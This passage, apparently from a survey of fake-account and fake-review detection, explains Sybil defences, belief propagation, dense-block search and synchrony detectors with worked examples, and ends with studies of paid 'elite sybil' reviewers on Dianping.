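The links between fake accounts also seem to have been accidental. If an organiser had linked the accounts to make them look established, those links should have come first, but they were scattered through each account's history. Yang and colleagues suggest that the software running the accounts targeted popular users, some of which happened to be other fake accounts.

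The sample contains only fakes that Renren caught. About 100,000 came from a detector that flags accounts that send many friend requests to people who don't know one another, and it would tend to miss fakes that befriend only one another. But the other 560,000 came from earlier methods, such as keyword filters and user reports, so the detector's bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine Renren accounts, users accepted 26% of the fake accounts' friend requests, compared with 79% of the genuine accounts'. *SybilDefender*, by Wei, Xu and colleagues, cites an experiment by Bilge and colleagues in which users accepted about 20% of a bogus Facebook account's friend requests.

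Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *The Socialbot Network*, using programs that controlled Facebook accounts and imitated real users. According to Adweek's *Beware*, 102 of these accounts sent 8,570 friend requests over eight weeks, and people accepted 3,055 of them, or 36%. The paper's abstract gives success rates of up to 80%. At the average of 30 friends per account, a 40-account campaign would have 1,200 attack edges after eight weeks. Most people in these experiments refused, but an organiser can send more requests.

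Accounts run by language models can hold a conversation, so they may gain genuine friends with less effort than those earlier programs did. This is an inference, since these experiments predate such accounts and did not measure the effort each friendship took. Even if it is wrong, fake accounts on Renren had already made far too many genuine friends for the guarantees to help.

Friendships can still provide evidence when attack edges are plentiful. On Renren, about one in 26 pairs of a genuine user's early friends knew each other, compared with one in 1,700 for a fake. A simple rule that combined this measure with the number of friend requests and the share accepted caught 98.7% of the fakes in a hand-checked sample and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the genuine users. The sample had equal numbers of fake and genuine users. Renren had already caught those fakes by other means, so the rule may catch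 a smaller share of undiscovered fakes.

In *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* (2016), Schonebeck, Snook and Yu call the guarantees of older methods "empty" when fakes can freely befriend gullible people. They assume that a random fraction of genuine users will accept any friend request, while the rest refuse fakes. A fake can then collect many friends, but they will be scattered across the network, whereas a genuine user's friends tend to be close to one another. The method certifies as genuine only accounts in the well-connected core and leaves those at the edges unclassified. A site can use the results to choose whose votes to count, but not to justify banning anyone.

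Another response is to discount the links of people who are likely to accept fakes. *Íntegro* predicts who these people are from their activity, gives their links less weight and then spreads trust much as SybilRank does. It outperformed SybilRank at Tuenti. Its advantage depends on how well it predicts who will be fooled, and a more convincing fake may fool different people.

### Genuine accounts that look isolated

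These methods also assume that genuine accounts are well connected to one another, so that a short walk from a trusted account can reach any of them. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared four methods, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, and found that all four in effect identify the community around the trusted account. A genuine user in another town or age group may have few links to that community, and so looks much like a fake.

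Viswanath and colleagues tested four methods of ranking accounts by their links to trusted accounts. They used an artificial network of 512 genuine accounts, with 256 fakes attached by 40 links. They gradually rewired the friendships between genuine accounts until only five links joined one half to the other, keeping each account's number of friends the same. As the halves separated, the AUC of all four methods fell close to 0.5, the level expected from random guessing.

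Eight real networks showed the same trend. In each one, the researchers added one fake for every four genuine accounts, and one attack edge for every 20 genuine friendships. The AUC tended to be lower in networks that divided more strongly into communities (correlation −0.81). The number of attack edges per fake doesn't explain this, because the least divided network had about seven and the most divided had fewer than one.

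Cao and colleagues address this problem by placing seeds in every large community. At Tuenti, software found the communities, and staff checked about 100 accounts to choose the seeds. In simulations with five loosely connected communities, spreading out the seeds improved accuracy for every method tested. Using many seeds also limits the damage if one is fake. However, an attacker who discovers a seed can befriend accounts near it, and SybilRank's accuracy fell when the simulated attack edges were concentrated around one seed.

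### Why review sites are a poor fit

Users of review sites have far fewer friends on the site than Tuenti's users, who averaged about 250 each. Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove (2013), in *Iolaus*, collected every Yelp rating of businesses in Boston and San Francisco, along with the raters' friendships. The Boston network had 383,557 people, who averaged fewer than five friends each. People in the main connected network gave only 68% of Boston's ratings and 79% of San Francisco's. Trust that starts in the main network cannot reach anyone outside it, so a genuine customer with no friends on Yelp gets the same score as a throwaway account.

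New accounts have this problem on any site. *Friend or Faux* (2020) explains that the connections of genuine and fake users differ only after the users have made a reasonable share of them, so these methods tend to leave out new users. A site could wait before scoring new accounts, as Tuenti did, but by then a throwaway account may have posted its only review.

Ratings are also easier to distort than a whole social network. A few thousand undetected fake accounts among a million may do little harm if they are spread out, but ten admitted through one attack edge can greatly change the average rating of a restaurant with ten reviews.

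Iolaus therefore limits how much fakes can influence a rating instead of trying to identify them. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues call this approach sybil tolerance in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*. Iolaus calculates a separate average for each reader, giving each rater a weight between 0 and the number of separate paths by which their rating can reach that reader. Each friendship can carry a total weight of one, so when several raters' paths use the same friendship, Iolaus scales down the weight each sends through it until the total fits. If 40 fake accounts have four attack edges in total, their combined weight cannot exceed 4, and creating another thousand accounts would not raise that limit.

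Even under this limit, fake accounts with many attack edges could take a large share of the total rating weight, because they compete with genuine raters for a small capacity. Everyone's ratings must reach the reader through the reader's own friendships, so for a reader with four friends, the weights of all raters together cannot exceed 4.

Iolaus deals with bought ratings separately by converting stars into ranks. It sorts a person's n ratings from lowest to highest and gives the one in position i a score of (i − 0.5)/n, averaging the scores of tied ratings. If someone gives one business five stars and two others two stars, those ratings score 0.83, 0.33 and 0.33. If someone's only rating is five stars, it scores 0.5, the middle of the scale, so a seller gains little by buying it. The same rule weakens a genuine customer's five-star review when it is their only one, and the average person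 in the Yelp data had written fewer than two reviews.

To measure how much Iolaus worsens rankings for honest users, Molavi Kakhki and colleagues took 500 people who had rated at least ten businesses and tried to use other people's ratings to predict how each person would rank those businesses. Iolaus put pairs of businesses in the right order 70.2% of the time in Boston, compared with 72.4% for Yelp's averages. In San Francisco the figures were 70.3% and 71.2%. The loss in accuracy is small, but the test leaves out the occasional reviewers whose ratings Iolaus changes most.

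They then simulated attacks that tried to promote a poorly rated business with ten reviews, using up to 200 attack edges or 200 bought ratings. In both cases the business rose much less under Iolaus than under SumUp, an earlier method that accepts or rejects whole votes. Bought ratings were the more powerful attack because they came from genuine users with ordinary friendships.

The simulation chose those users at random, and most of them had written very few reviews. Paid reviewers with long histories, including elite sybils, would lose much less from the conversion to ranks. For example, if an account has rated nine businesses lower, its five-star rating of a tenth becomes 0.95. He and colleagues saw Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers on Facebook, and those reviewers may also have many genuine friends. A friendship network gives little reason to suspect them, although the products they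 have reviewed in common may still link them to each other.

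## Finding groups through the products they review

A fake review earns little, so people who write them for a living review many products, often the same ones as their colleagues. *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, 2012) looked for groups of such reviewers in 109,518 Amazon reviews by 53,469 people. It found 7,052 sets of two or more accounts that had reviewed at least three of the same products.

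Three accounts in one of these groups gave five stars to the same two music-recording programs and the same aquarium screensaver. All nine reviews appeared on 4 or 8 December 2004, and the accounts had reviewed nothing else. Each account looked genuine when examined alone. The nine texts were all different, and five had only "helpful" votes from readers.

Eight employees of online shopping companies judged 2,431 of the groups. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.11 for the students who judged single hotel reviews in Ott and colleagues' experiment. The employees had received a list of warning signs from the researchers, which probably raised their agreement, but they also said that comparing a group's members made the task easier.

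Some groups of accounts review the same products by coincidence. For example, many people have reviewed the iPod, the iPhone and the iPad without knowing one another. Later methods therefore analyse the whole review graph, a network that links accounts to the products or businesses they reviewed, rather than only the overlaps between a few accounts.

A small invented graph shows how these methods work. Four paid accounts have each given five stars to the same four clients: a garage, a locksmith, a florist and a gym. Four local residents have all praised the same bakery, and each has criticised a different client. The graph has 13 nodes (eight accounts and five businesses) and 24 links.

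### Passing estimates of honesty along the links

FraudEagle, from *Opinion Fraud Detection in Online Reviews by Network Effects* (Akoglu, Chandy and Faloutsos, 2013), estimates which accounts are honest and which products are good, without labelled examples. Like the method of Fei and colleagues, it uses belief propagation, but it uses reviews to link accounts to products instead of linking reviewers who shared a burst.

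The method starts from a table of how well each kind of review fits each kind of account and business. These numbers are illustrative:

| Review | Good business | Bad business |
|---|---|---|
| Praise from an honest account | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Praise from a dishonest account | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Criticism from an honest account | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Criticism from a dishonest account | 0.8 | 0.2 |

As *False Information on Web and Social Media* explains, the probability of any complete set of labels is then proportional to

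Π φᵢ(yᵢ) × Π γᵢⱼ(yᵢ, yⱼ)

where yᵢ is the label of node i, φᵢ is the starting estimate for that node, and γᵢⱼ is the table entry for the review that joins i and j. Even 13 nodes have 8,192 possible sets of labels, and a real site has far too many to check. Belief propagation finds an approximate answer by having each node repeatedly send estimates to the nodes it is linked to.

Suppose that their posting histories give each paid account a 30% chance of being honest and each resident an 80% chance. Praise from a paid account then has a weight of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41, for the garage being good and 0.59 for it being bad. Criticism from a resident has weights of 0.24 for good and 0.76 for bad. The garage has four paid reviews and one resident's review, so its totals are 0.41⁴ × 0.24 for good and 0.59⁴ × 0.76 for bad, which give it a 7% chance of being good.

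The method now passes an estimate of the garage's quality back to each reviewer, leaving out that reviewer's own contribution so that it isn't counted as independent support. Without one paid account's praise, the garage is 10% likely to be good. A dishonest account is about four times as likely as an honest one to praise such a business, so the paid account's chance of being honest falls from 30% to 9%. Combining the estimates from all four clients lowers it to 0.1%.

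The result depends heavily on the starting estimates. The last two columns of this table show what happens when every account starts at 50%, so that the algorithm has only the ratings to go on:

| | With posting histories, after one round | Ratings only, after one round | Ratings only, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid accounts honest | 0.1% | 75% | 98% |
| Residents honest | 97% | 46% | 10% |
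| Clients good | 7% | 65% | 93% |
| Bakery good | 99% | 69% | 32% |

With ratings alone, the algorithm classes the honest critics as fake and the paid accounts as honest, because paid accounts outnumber critics at every client. It then counts the critics' praise of the bakery against it. If honest critics were in the majority, the same calculation would tend to favour them.

FraudEagle can start from outside information about accounts when a site has it. SpEagle, which Rayana and Akoglu published in 2015, computes its starting estimates from the reviews' text, times and ratings. *EGGS* (2020) traces both methods back to NetProbe, a detector of fraudulent sellers and buyers on eBay.

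SpEagle's AUC averaged about 0.78 on three sets of Yelp reviews, though the labels again came from Yelp's own filter. *Opinion Spam Detection* (2022) links reviewers directly to one another and uses a classifier to decide which links to keep. It improved on both earlier methods, but it still makes many errors, with an AUC of 0.754 on Yelp's Chicago reviews.

### Searching for dense blocks

Four accounts that all review the same four businesses form a dense block, meaning a part of the graph with unusually many links. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed an algorithm to find such blocks without estimating anybody's honesty. It gives any set S of accounts and products the score

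g(S) = f(S) / |S|

where |S| is the number of nodes in the set and f(S) is the total suspicion attached to them and to the links between them. In the simplest version, every link counts as 1 and the nodes count as nothing, so the score is links divided by nodes. The share of possible links that exist would be a poor alternative, because one account with one review would form a perfect block.

Fraudar starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node whose removal leaves the highest score, which in the simple version is the node with the fewest remaining links. It records the score after each removal and returns the highest-scoring set. The small graph starts with a score of 24/13, or 1.85. Fraudar first removes the residents, who have two links each, and removes the bakery as its links disappear. That leaves the paid accounts and their clients, with 16 links among eight nodes and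 a score of 2.0. Removing any one of them would reduce the score to 1.71, so Fraudar returns this block.

Fraudar never restores a node it has removed, so it can miss the best block, but Hooi and colleagues prove that the set it returns scores at least half as much as the best one. In the simple version, every node in the best block must have at least as many links inside the block as the block's score, or removing it would raise the score. Just before Fraudar first removes a member of that block, the block is still whole, so that member has at least as many links as the block's score. Fraudar removes the node with the fewest links, so every other remaining node has at least that many too. Each link joins two nodes, so the remaining set scores at least half as much as the best block.

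A site can use this guarantee to work out the most fraud it could be missing. If Fraudar's best block scores 5, no block anywhere in the graph scores more than 10. For a set of TripAdvisor reviews, the researchers calculated that 50 fake accounts with 100 to 1,000 clients must make fewer than 2% of the possible links, or they are certain to be detected. With 100 clients, this means fewer than two reviews per account. The calculation assumes that at least half of each client's reviews are fake.

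Camouflage, ordinary activity that makes a fake account resemble a genuine one, does not reduce the block's score. If the paid accounts also review businesses that are not clients, the new links fall outside the block and do not change its links or nodes. The full version of Fraudar keeps this property while giving less weight to popular products, so that a link to a product with d reviews counts as 1/log(d + 5). The weight depends on the product's review count because an account could lower a weight based on its own count by posting more.

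Camouflage can still cause Fraudar to include an honest business in its result. If all four paid accounts review the bakery, their original block still scores 2.0, but adding the bakery raises the score to 20/9, or about 2.2. Fraudar would then return the bakery along with the clients.

Hooi and colleagues tested the method by adding 200 fake accounts and 200 fake products to a sample of Amazon reviews. With or without camouflage, F1 for the fake accounts was above 0.95 once they had made at least 4% of their possible links to the fake products, which is eight reviews per account. The 2,000 genuine accounts had written only about one review each in the sample, so the planted block was easy to detect.

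A harder test used 1.47 billion follower links from Twitter in 2009. Fraudar found 4,031 accounts following 4,313 others, with 68% of the possible links between the two groups present. The researchers examined samples of both groups without knowing which accounts Fraudar had flagged. They labelled 57% of the sampled followers and 40% of the sampled accounts they followed as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers. Many of the flagged accounts had also advertised services that sell followers. This is good evidence that the flagged accounts were largely fraudulent, but banning them all might have removed many genuine users.

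Fraudar's running time grows only slightly faster than the number of links. *Dupin* (2025) runs dense-block searches in parallel to scale them up further.

### Spreading 500 reviews over more accounts

Suppose that an agent has sold 50 reviews each to ten products. With every link counted equally, the campaign's score depends on how many accounts share the work:

| Accounts | Reviews per account | Links / nodes | Score |
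|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 / 60 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 / 110 | 4.5 |
| 250 | 2 | 500 / 260 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 / 510 | 1.0 |

A block's score is always lower than the average number of reviews its accounts have written inside it. If each account posts only two, the score stays below 2 whichever products they review. With a score of 1.9, the campaign would be indistinguishable from ordinary customers, but it would need five times as many accounts as it did with a score of 8.3.

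The score also stays low only if the agent doesn't reuse the accounts. If the same 250 accounts take on five orders of this size, each for ten different products, they will have made 2,500 links among 300 nodes, and the score will be back at 8.3. Dispersal is therefore hardest to sustain for an agent with regular clients and a limited supply of accounts.

Very large campaigns have enough accounts to reduce the overlap in what those accounts target. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) describes one on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that used 3 million accounts to follow only 20 customers. The share of possible links between these accounts and customers that actually existed was close to normal. The paper lists Fraudar among the methods that such reduced overlap can defeat.

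An agent can also give each account different products to review. Xu and Zhang, in *Combating Product Review Spam Campaigns via Multiple Heterogeneous Pairwise Features*, studied reviewers on Amazon's Chinese site, where organisers had assigned different products of the same brand to different people, so two reviewers in a campaign may share a brand but no product. They compared pairs of reviewers from 1,937 accounts labelled as campaign members and 3,118 labelled as genuine. Similar ratings of the same brands (chi-squared statistic 31,118) distinguished pairs of campaign members much better than similar ratings of the same products (6,943). A detector can therefore recover some of the links between such accounts by grouping products by brand or seller.

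### Accounts that act at the same time

Fraudar ignores dates, so ten reviews posted in a week count the same as ten posted over five years. Facebook's detectors also use dates. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looked for accounts that sold likes to make a Page appear popular. It defines lockstep behaviour as at least n accounts liking the same m Pages, with all the likes for any one Page falling within a set period. The periods for different Pages can be months apart. A looser version allows each account to miss a few of the Pages.

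With n and m both set to 4 and a period of one week, the paid accounts in the small graph are in lockstep if they all reviewed the garage in one week, the florist in another, and so on. The residents are not in lockstep because they have only the bakery in common.

A large site has too many combinations of accounts and Pages to check them all, so CopyCatch starts from a random like and collects the accounts that liked the same Page at about the same time. It then looks for other Pages these accounts have in common. To include more accounts, it alternates between adjusting the set of Pages and adjusting the time for each Page. Facebook runs the search from many starting points at once.

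Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect with limits of 20 accounts, five Pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. Once a campaign's accounts have all liked the same four Pages, no more than 19 of them can like any further Page in one week without detection. That is fewer than three likes a day, however many accounts the campaign has. The figure assumes the search finds every group that breaks the limits and the organiser fills one order after another. Nobody knows the best strategy against the rule, because finding it would mean solving an open problem in graph theory.

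The same limits would catch the 50 accounts that reviewed ten products each if each product's reviews all appeared within a week. If the agent spread them evenly over 60 days, each product would get about six a week and the rule would detect none of the accounts, although Fraudar's score would still be 8.3. Using 250 accounts with two reviews each would evade both methods, since no account would have reviewed five of the products.

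Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters that CopyCatch found in February 2013, and all 22 came from deceit. With a sample this small, up to about 13% of all clusters could still have been mistakes. Malicious browser extensions caused 13 of the 22, and other malware, stolen passwords or trickery caused four. Only five consisted of fake accounts. Facebook removed some of the past month's likes from the accounts it caught and stopped them from liking Pages for a month, so it often penalized real people who had lost control of their accounts.

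The researchers also ran the search 20 times from different starting points. After the eleventh run, only 13% of the accounts caught in each run were new. This shows that CopyCatch had found most of the attacks it could detect. The researchers take it as a sign that CopyCatch had found most of the attacks overall, but attacks too small or too slow to fit the definition would not appear in any run.

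*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which compares accounts in pairs. Two actions match if they involve the same target, or come from the same IP address, within a period such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions, counting each match once. If two accounts each like ten Pages and eight of the likes match, their similarity is 8/(10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. SynchroTrap links every pair whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a cluster. Li and colleagues' co-bursting links between Dianping reviewers also depend on a shared target and a shared time.

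Unlike Fraudar's score, this similarity falls when accounts add camouflage. If each of the two accounts also likes ten unrelated Pages, their similarity drops from 0.67 to 0.25.

SynchroTrap found more than two million accounts in August 2013. Facebook's security staff estimated precision from random samples:

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Facebook Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
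| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |

Facebook's other detectors had missed 555,000 of the 730,000 accounts that liked Pages. The method also found accounts that friendship links would not have exposed. When Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the accounts, many ranked near the bottom, but others ranked in the middle or near the top. The recall is unknown because nobody knew how many malicious accounts Facebook had.

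Cao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could spread out their actions, and they calculate an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one target undetected. But with one-hour matching periods and a one-week search, their formula gives about 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is no practical limit. They argue more persuasively that economics restricts how far attackers can spread out their actions, because customers often want a fixed number of likes or reviews by a deadline and an attacker has a limited number of machines to post from.

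Beutel and colleagues suggest using CopyCatch on product reviews, but these results may not carry over fully to review sites. The 730,000 accounts in SynchroTrap's Page campaigns made 357 million likes, or about 490 each. Many reviewers write only one or two reviews, which gives a detector far less overlap to measure.

### Honest groups that look coordinated

Belief propagation can spread suspicion to genuine customers of a business that bought fake reviews. Suppose a fifth resident, also with an 80% chance of being honest, was pleased with the garage and gave it five stars. The four paid reviews have already made the garage look bad, so this truthful review lowers the resident's chance of being honest to 45%. A long history of reviews elsewhere could offset that drop, but an occasional reviewer doesn't have one.

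Dense-block searches can flag honest reviewers who share a neighbourhood or a taste. If 60 neighbours have each reviewed six of the same 15 local restaurants, they form 360 links among 75 nodes and score 4.8. That is well above the score of the campaign that used 250 accounts, and slightly above that of the one that used 100. Hooi and colleagues point out that the densest honest blocks largely determine which fraud is detectable, since a sparser fraudulent block is unlikely to stand out.

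Fans of one author can look even more suspicious. If 300 readers have each reviewed eight of a novelist's ten books, their score is 2,400/310, or 7.7, nearly as high as the 50 paid accounts' score. Fraudar gives less weight to reviews of popular products, which helps in some cases. With natural logarithms, the readers score 1.4 and the paid accounts 2.1 if the campaign's products have no other reviews. If each of those products also has 450 genuine reviews, the paid accounts score only 1.3, and the readers look more suspicious.

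Adding dates would clear most of the neighbours, who visit the same restaurants at different times over several years, but not keen readers who review every new novel in the week it comes out. Twenty such readers who reviewed the same five novels would exactly meet CopyCatch's example limits, even if the novels came out a year apart. Linking reviewers by brand creates a similar problem for loyal customers of one manufacturer.

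SynchroTrap can also group accounts that have little in common. If one account resembles a second and the second resembles a third, all three end up in the same cluster, even when the first and third share nothing. Facebook reduced this risk by cancelling only actions that matched at least one action of every other account in the cluster.

*Detection of opinion spam based on anomalous rating deviation* (2016) argues that accusing honest reviewers probably harms a site more than missing some spam, because it offends them and causes a public backlash. Even at 99% precision, Facebook would wrongly flag about 7,300 accounts for their Page likes in one month. It therefore ignored clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, after finding that almost all the accounts in larger ones were malicious. A review site with the same cutoff would leave the 60 neighbours alone, but it would also miss a restaurant's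 40 bought reviews unless the accounts behind them belonged to a cluster of at least 200.

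## How paid reviewers changed when filters improved

CopyCatch and SynchroTrap work best against accounts that do little except paid work. On Dianping, spammers responded to better filtering by switching to accounts with good reputations. Li and colleagues, who included a Dianping employee, reported in 2016 that spammers were hijacking, buying or building up such accounts. Zheng, Xue and colleagues studied these accounts in detail in *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter* (2018) and named them elite sybils.

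An elite sybil is an account that has a high rating on the site and posts mostly ordinary reviews, with some fake ones for pay. Operators build up some of these accounts specifically to post fake reviews. Others belong to genuine users who take an occasional paid job, so most of the ordinary reviews that help hide their fake ones are honest accounts of places they have been.

### What a fake review cost

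For a month, the researchers posed as would-be reviewers and contacted organisations that recruited on Chinese social media, but they did not post any fake reviews. A business that wanted a better rating paid an agent, who passed the order to leaders, who recruited the reviewers. A leader either supplied the text and photographs or approved the reviewer's own draft, and controlled when the review appeared. Three to seven days later, the leader checked that the review was still on the site and then paid for it.

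One organisation's rates depended on the account's rating:

| Account's rating on Dianping | Pay per review |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 star | $0.30 |
| 2 stars | $0.75 |
| 3 stars | $1.50 |
| 4 stars | $3.74 |
| 5 or 6 stars | $5.98 |

Zheng and colleagues explain that reviews from highly rated accounts have more influence, are more likely to appear on a store's front page and are less likely to disappear. Because leaders paid only for reviews that lasted, the filter widened the gap in earnings between these accounts and the cheapest ones. If one in ten reviews from the cheapest accounts survived and two in three from the best, as the study's filtering figures roughly suggest, a review from the cheapest accounts would earn 3 cents on average and one from the best about $4.

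In one order, a store paid about $3,000 for 500 positive reviews, or $6 each, and the organisation promised a second round if Dianping deleted them. *Think Outside the Dataset* cites higher prices elsewhere, at $10 to $25 for a fake review of a business. Forty reviews would cost $400 to $1,000 at those prices, compared with about $240 at the top rate on Dianping.

### How well the filter coped

Zheng and colleagues collected 10.5 million reviews that 3.6 million users posted between January 2014 and June 2015. Their detector, ElsieDet, identified 21,871 regular sybil accounts and 12,292 elite ones, which together had posted more than 108,100 fake reviews. It sorted the regular accounts into 566 "communities". Zheng and colleagues report in their introduction that these communities ran 2,164 campaigns, but they give 4,162 in a later section and do not explain the difference.

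Dianping's filter was effective against the regular accounts. Of these, 80% had lost more than 90% of their reviews, while 80% of genuine users had lost less than 20% of theirs. But the filter had caught less than 33.7% of the elite accounts' fake reviews. In more than 80% of elite accounts, fakes made up about a fifth of the reviews or less.

Dianping's filter was also inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues describe three elite accounts that worked for the same community and behaved alike. Dianping had removed none of the first account's reviews, some of the second's and all of the third's, including those that ElsieDet classified as honest.

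The study found that 30.2% of cinemas, 7.7% of hotels and 5.5% of restaurants had bought reviews. However, its sample started with four stores that had used the same organisation and grew by following their reviewers to other stores, and so on. This favours stores that share reviewers with known buyers, so the percentages may be too high for Dianping as a whole.

### Finding the careless accounts first

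ElsieDet first finds groups of regular sybil accounts, then works out when each group was promoting each store, and finally looks for other accounts that keep appearing in those periods.

The first phase compares accounts in pairs. Two reviews match if they are of the same store, fall within a set time of each other, and both give one star or both give five. The similarity of accounts u and v is

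Sim(u, v) = (u's matching reviews + v's matching reviews) / (all of u's reviews + all of v's reviews)

This is close to SynchroTrap's measure, with the star rating as an extra condition. If two regular sybil accounts have 12 reviews each and 10 of them match, their similarity is 20/24, or 0.83. If two elite accounts also have 10 matching reviews but 50 reviews each, their similarity is 20/100, or 0.20. ElsieDet links only pairs above a threshold, so it misses many elite accounts at this step.

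The Louvain method then divides the linked accounts into communities. It starts with each account in its own group and merges groups as long as this raises modularity, a measure of how many more links fall inside the groups than expected by chance. On Dianping it produced 710 communities.

Some communities consist of neighbours who go to the same places, so a classifier has to separate them from the sybil communities. It uses eight features, including how similar the members are, how often they review the same store and how many districts they cover. The researchers trained and tested it on 170 communities that students had labelled, 117 of them as sybil, and it reached an AUC of 0.994. It then labelled 566 of all 710 communities as sybil and 144 as genuine.

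That AUC probably overstates the classifier's performance. The students called a community sybil if it met at least two of three conditions: Dianping had removed many of its reviews, its members kept posting similar reviews of one or two stores, or the stores had sudden jumps in reviews. Two of the classifier's features also measure repeated reviews of one store, so it could score well partly by applying the students' rule. The conditions also tend to select careless communities, which Dianping's filter already handled well.

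### Working out when a campaign ran

The second phase counts one community's reviews of one store in each week. ElsieDet then trims the few stray reviews that most campaigns have before and after the main activity. It calls a stretch of weeks sparse if more than half of them are empty. It finds the first sparse stretch from each end, removes the one with fewer reviews, and repeats until neither end has a sparse stretch.

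Suppose a community's weekly reviews of a garage are 1, 0, 0, 0, 6, 8, 0, 5, 7, 0, 0, 1. The first sparse stretch from the left is weeks 1 to 3, and the first from the right is weeks 10 to 12. Each contains one review, so the algorithm breaks the tie by removing the left stretch. It then removes week 4, which is empty, and then weeks 10 to 12. This leaves weeks 5 to 9 as the campaign window, with 26 of the 28 reviews. Week 7 stays because one empty week doesn't make a busy stretch sparse.

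Zheng and colleagues chose this approach over burst detection because honest promotions also cause bursts on Dianping, where stores offer discount coupons in return for favourable reviews. The approach also has an advantage against slow campaigns. When a busy shop's 40 bought reviews arrive over 60 days, a burst detector has to find them among 240 genuine ones. ElsieDet first filters out most of the genuine reviews, so 40 reviews from a known community would stand out however slowly they were posted, as long as few weeks had none. Campaigns on Dianping lasted 68 days on average, although 466 of them took only one day.

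### Computing a Sybilness score

The third phase scores accounts by how often they reviewed a community's clients during its campaigns. An honest customer may do this once by coincidence, but someone who takes paid work will do it repeatedly.

Busier campaigns count for more. If community C posted N_C(k) reviews in its campaign k, that campaign has the weight

P_C(k) = N_C(k) / (the number of reviews in C's largest campaign)

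An account's weighted total for the community, N, is the sum of its own reviews in each campaign multiplied by these weights. ElsieDet converts this total into a participation rate between 0 and 1:

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(N − μ)/σ))

Here μ is the mean of N for the community's users and σ measures how much N varies among them. An account with an average total therefore has a rate of 0.5. The Sybilness score adds up the results for all communities:

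f = Σ ρ × N

Suppose community A ran campaigns for a garage, a locksmith, a florist and a gym, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 reviews. Their weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. An elite account reviewed all four clients during the campaigns, so its total is 2.5. If μ is 1.5 and σ is 1, its participation rate is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, and community A contributes 0.73 × 2.5, or 1.83, to its score.

The account also posted one review in a campaign by community B that was half the size of B's largest campaign, so its total for B is 0.5. With the same μ and σ, the rate is 0.27 and the contribution is 0.13. The account's Sybilness score is 1.96.

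ElsieDet flags an account as an elite sybil if it belongs to no community and its participation rate is above 0.5 for at least one. The score then ranks the flagged accounts. Other accounts would fare as follows, with μ and σ unchanged:

| Account | Highest participation rate | Sybilness | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The elite account above | 0.73 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Honest customer of the garage | 0.38 | 0.38 | No |
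| Honest customer of the garage and the locksmith | 0.56 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Paid once by each of ten communities, always in its largest campaign | 0.38 | 3.78 | No |

The third row shows how a local resident could be flagged for visiting two businesses in the wrong months. The last row has the highest score in the table, but the rule checks one community at a time and misses it. This may help explain why 824 of the 1,000 top-ranked accounts on Dianping had worked for only one community. A site could avoid the problem by setting a threshold on the score itself.

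ElsieDet also scores individual reviews by multiplying the account's participation rate by the campaign's weight. The elite account's review of the garage scores 0.73 and its review of the gym 0.18. Reviews outside any campaign get no such score, so the site can discount the paid reviews and leave the honest ones alone.

### Checking the suspects by hand

Zheng and colleagues inspected a random sample of 1,000 flagged accounts and judged 907 to be elite sybils, a precision of 90.7%. Among the 1,000 accounts with the highest scores, they confirmed 938. If the random sample is representative, about 1,140 of the 12,292 flagged accounts were flagged by mistake.

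These checks are weak as ground truth. The inspectors used ElsieDet's own campaign windows to divide each account's reviews into suspicious and normal ones. They then confirmed an account if it had taken part in many campaigns, its suspicious reviews served the campaigns' purpose, and those reviews differed from its normal ones in time and place. The first condition is nearly what the score measures, and an honest resident who often reviewed popular local businesses could satisfy it. Nobody had payment records to show which accounts were paid, and recall is unknown. Dianping acknowledged the results, but the paper does not report that Dianping checked them against private data such as IP addresses.

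The researchers also tested whether the flagged accounts could give early warning of a campaign. Their rule raised an alert when these accounts posted more than seven reviews of one store within seven days. It detected 90.4% of campaigns over their full length and 56.8% from the first quarter, which is 17 days of an average campaign. Since the researchers had identified the accounts from the same campaigns, these figures do not measure how well the rule would predict new ones. The rule would also miss 40 reviews spread evenly over 60 days, because fewer than five would appear per week.

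### Better text is not enough, but better accounts might be

ElsieDet's similarity measure, windows and scores do not depend on the text of reviews. Zheng and colleagues therefore call it "immune to the AI attack", referring to an earlier experiment with machine-written Yelp reviews. They are right as far as the text goes, because if a language model rewrote every fake review on Dianping, the stores, dates and star ratings would stay the same, and so would the scores.

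Wording still matters indirectly through the training labels, because the students looked for similar reviews. If a language model makes every review different, whoever labels the next set of communities will have less evidence to use. Language models also make camouflage easier because they can write ordinary reviews. The two accounts whose similarity was 0.20 differed from the pair at 0.83 only in having 38 more ordinary reviews each.

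The method's greater weakness is that its campaign windows come from the careless accounts in the first phase. If a leader used only elite accounts, ElsieDet might find no community and therefore no window. With no windows to add up, the Sybilness formula would give every account a score of zero. ElsieDet could still catch these accounts if they had also worked alongside a careless community for another client.

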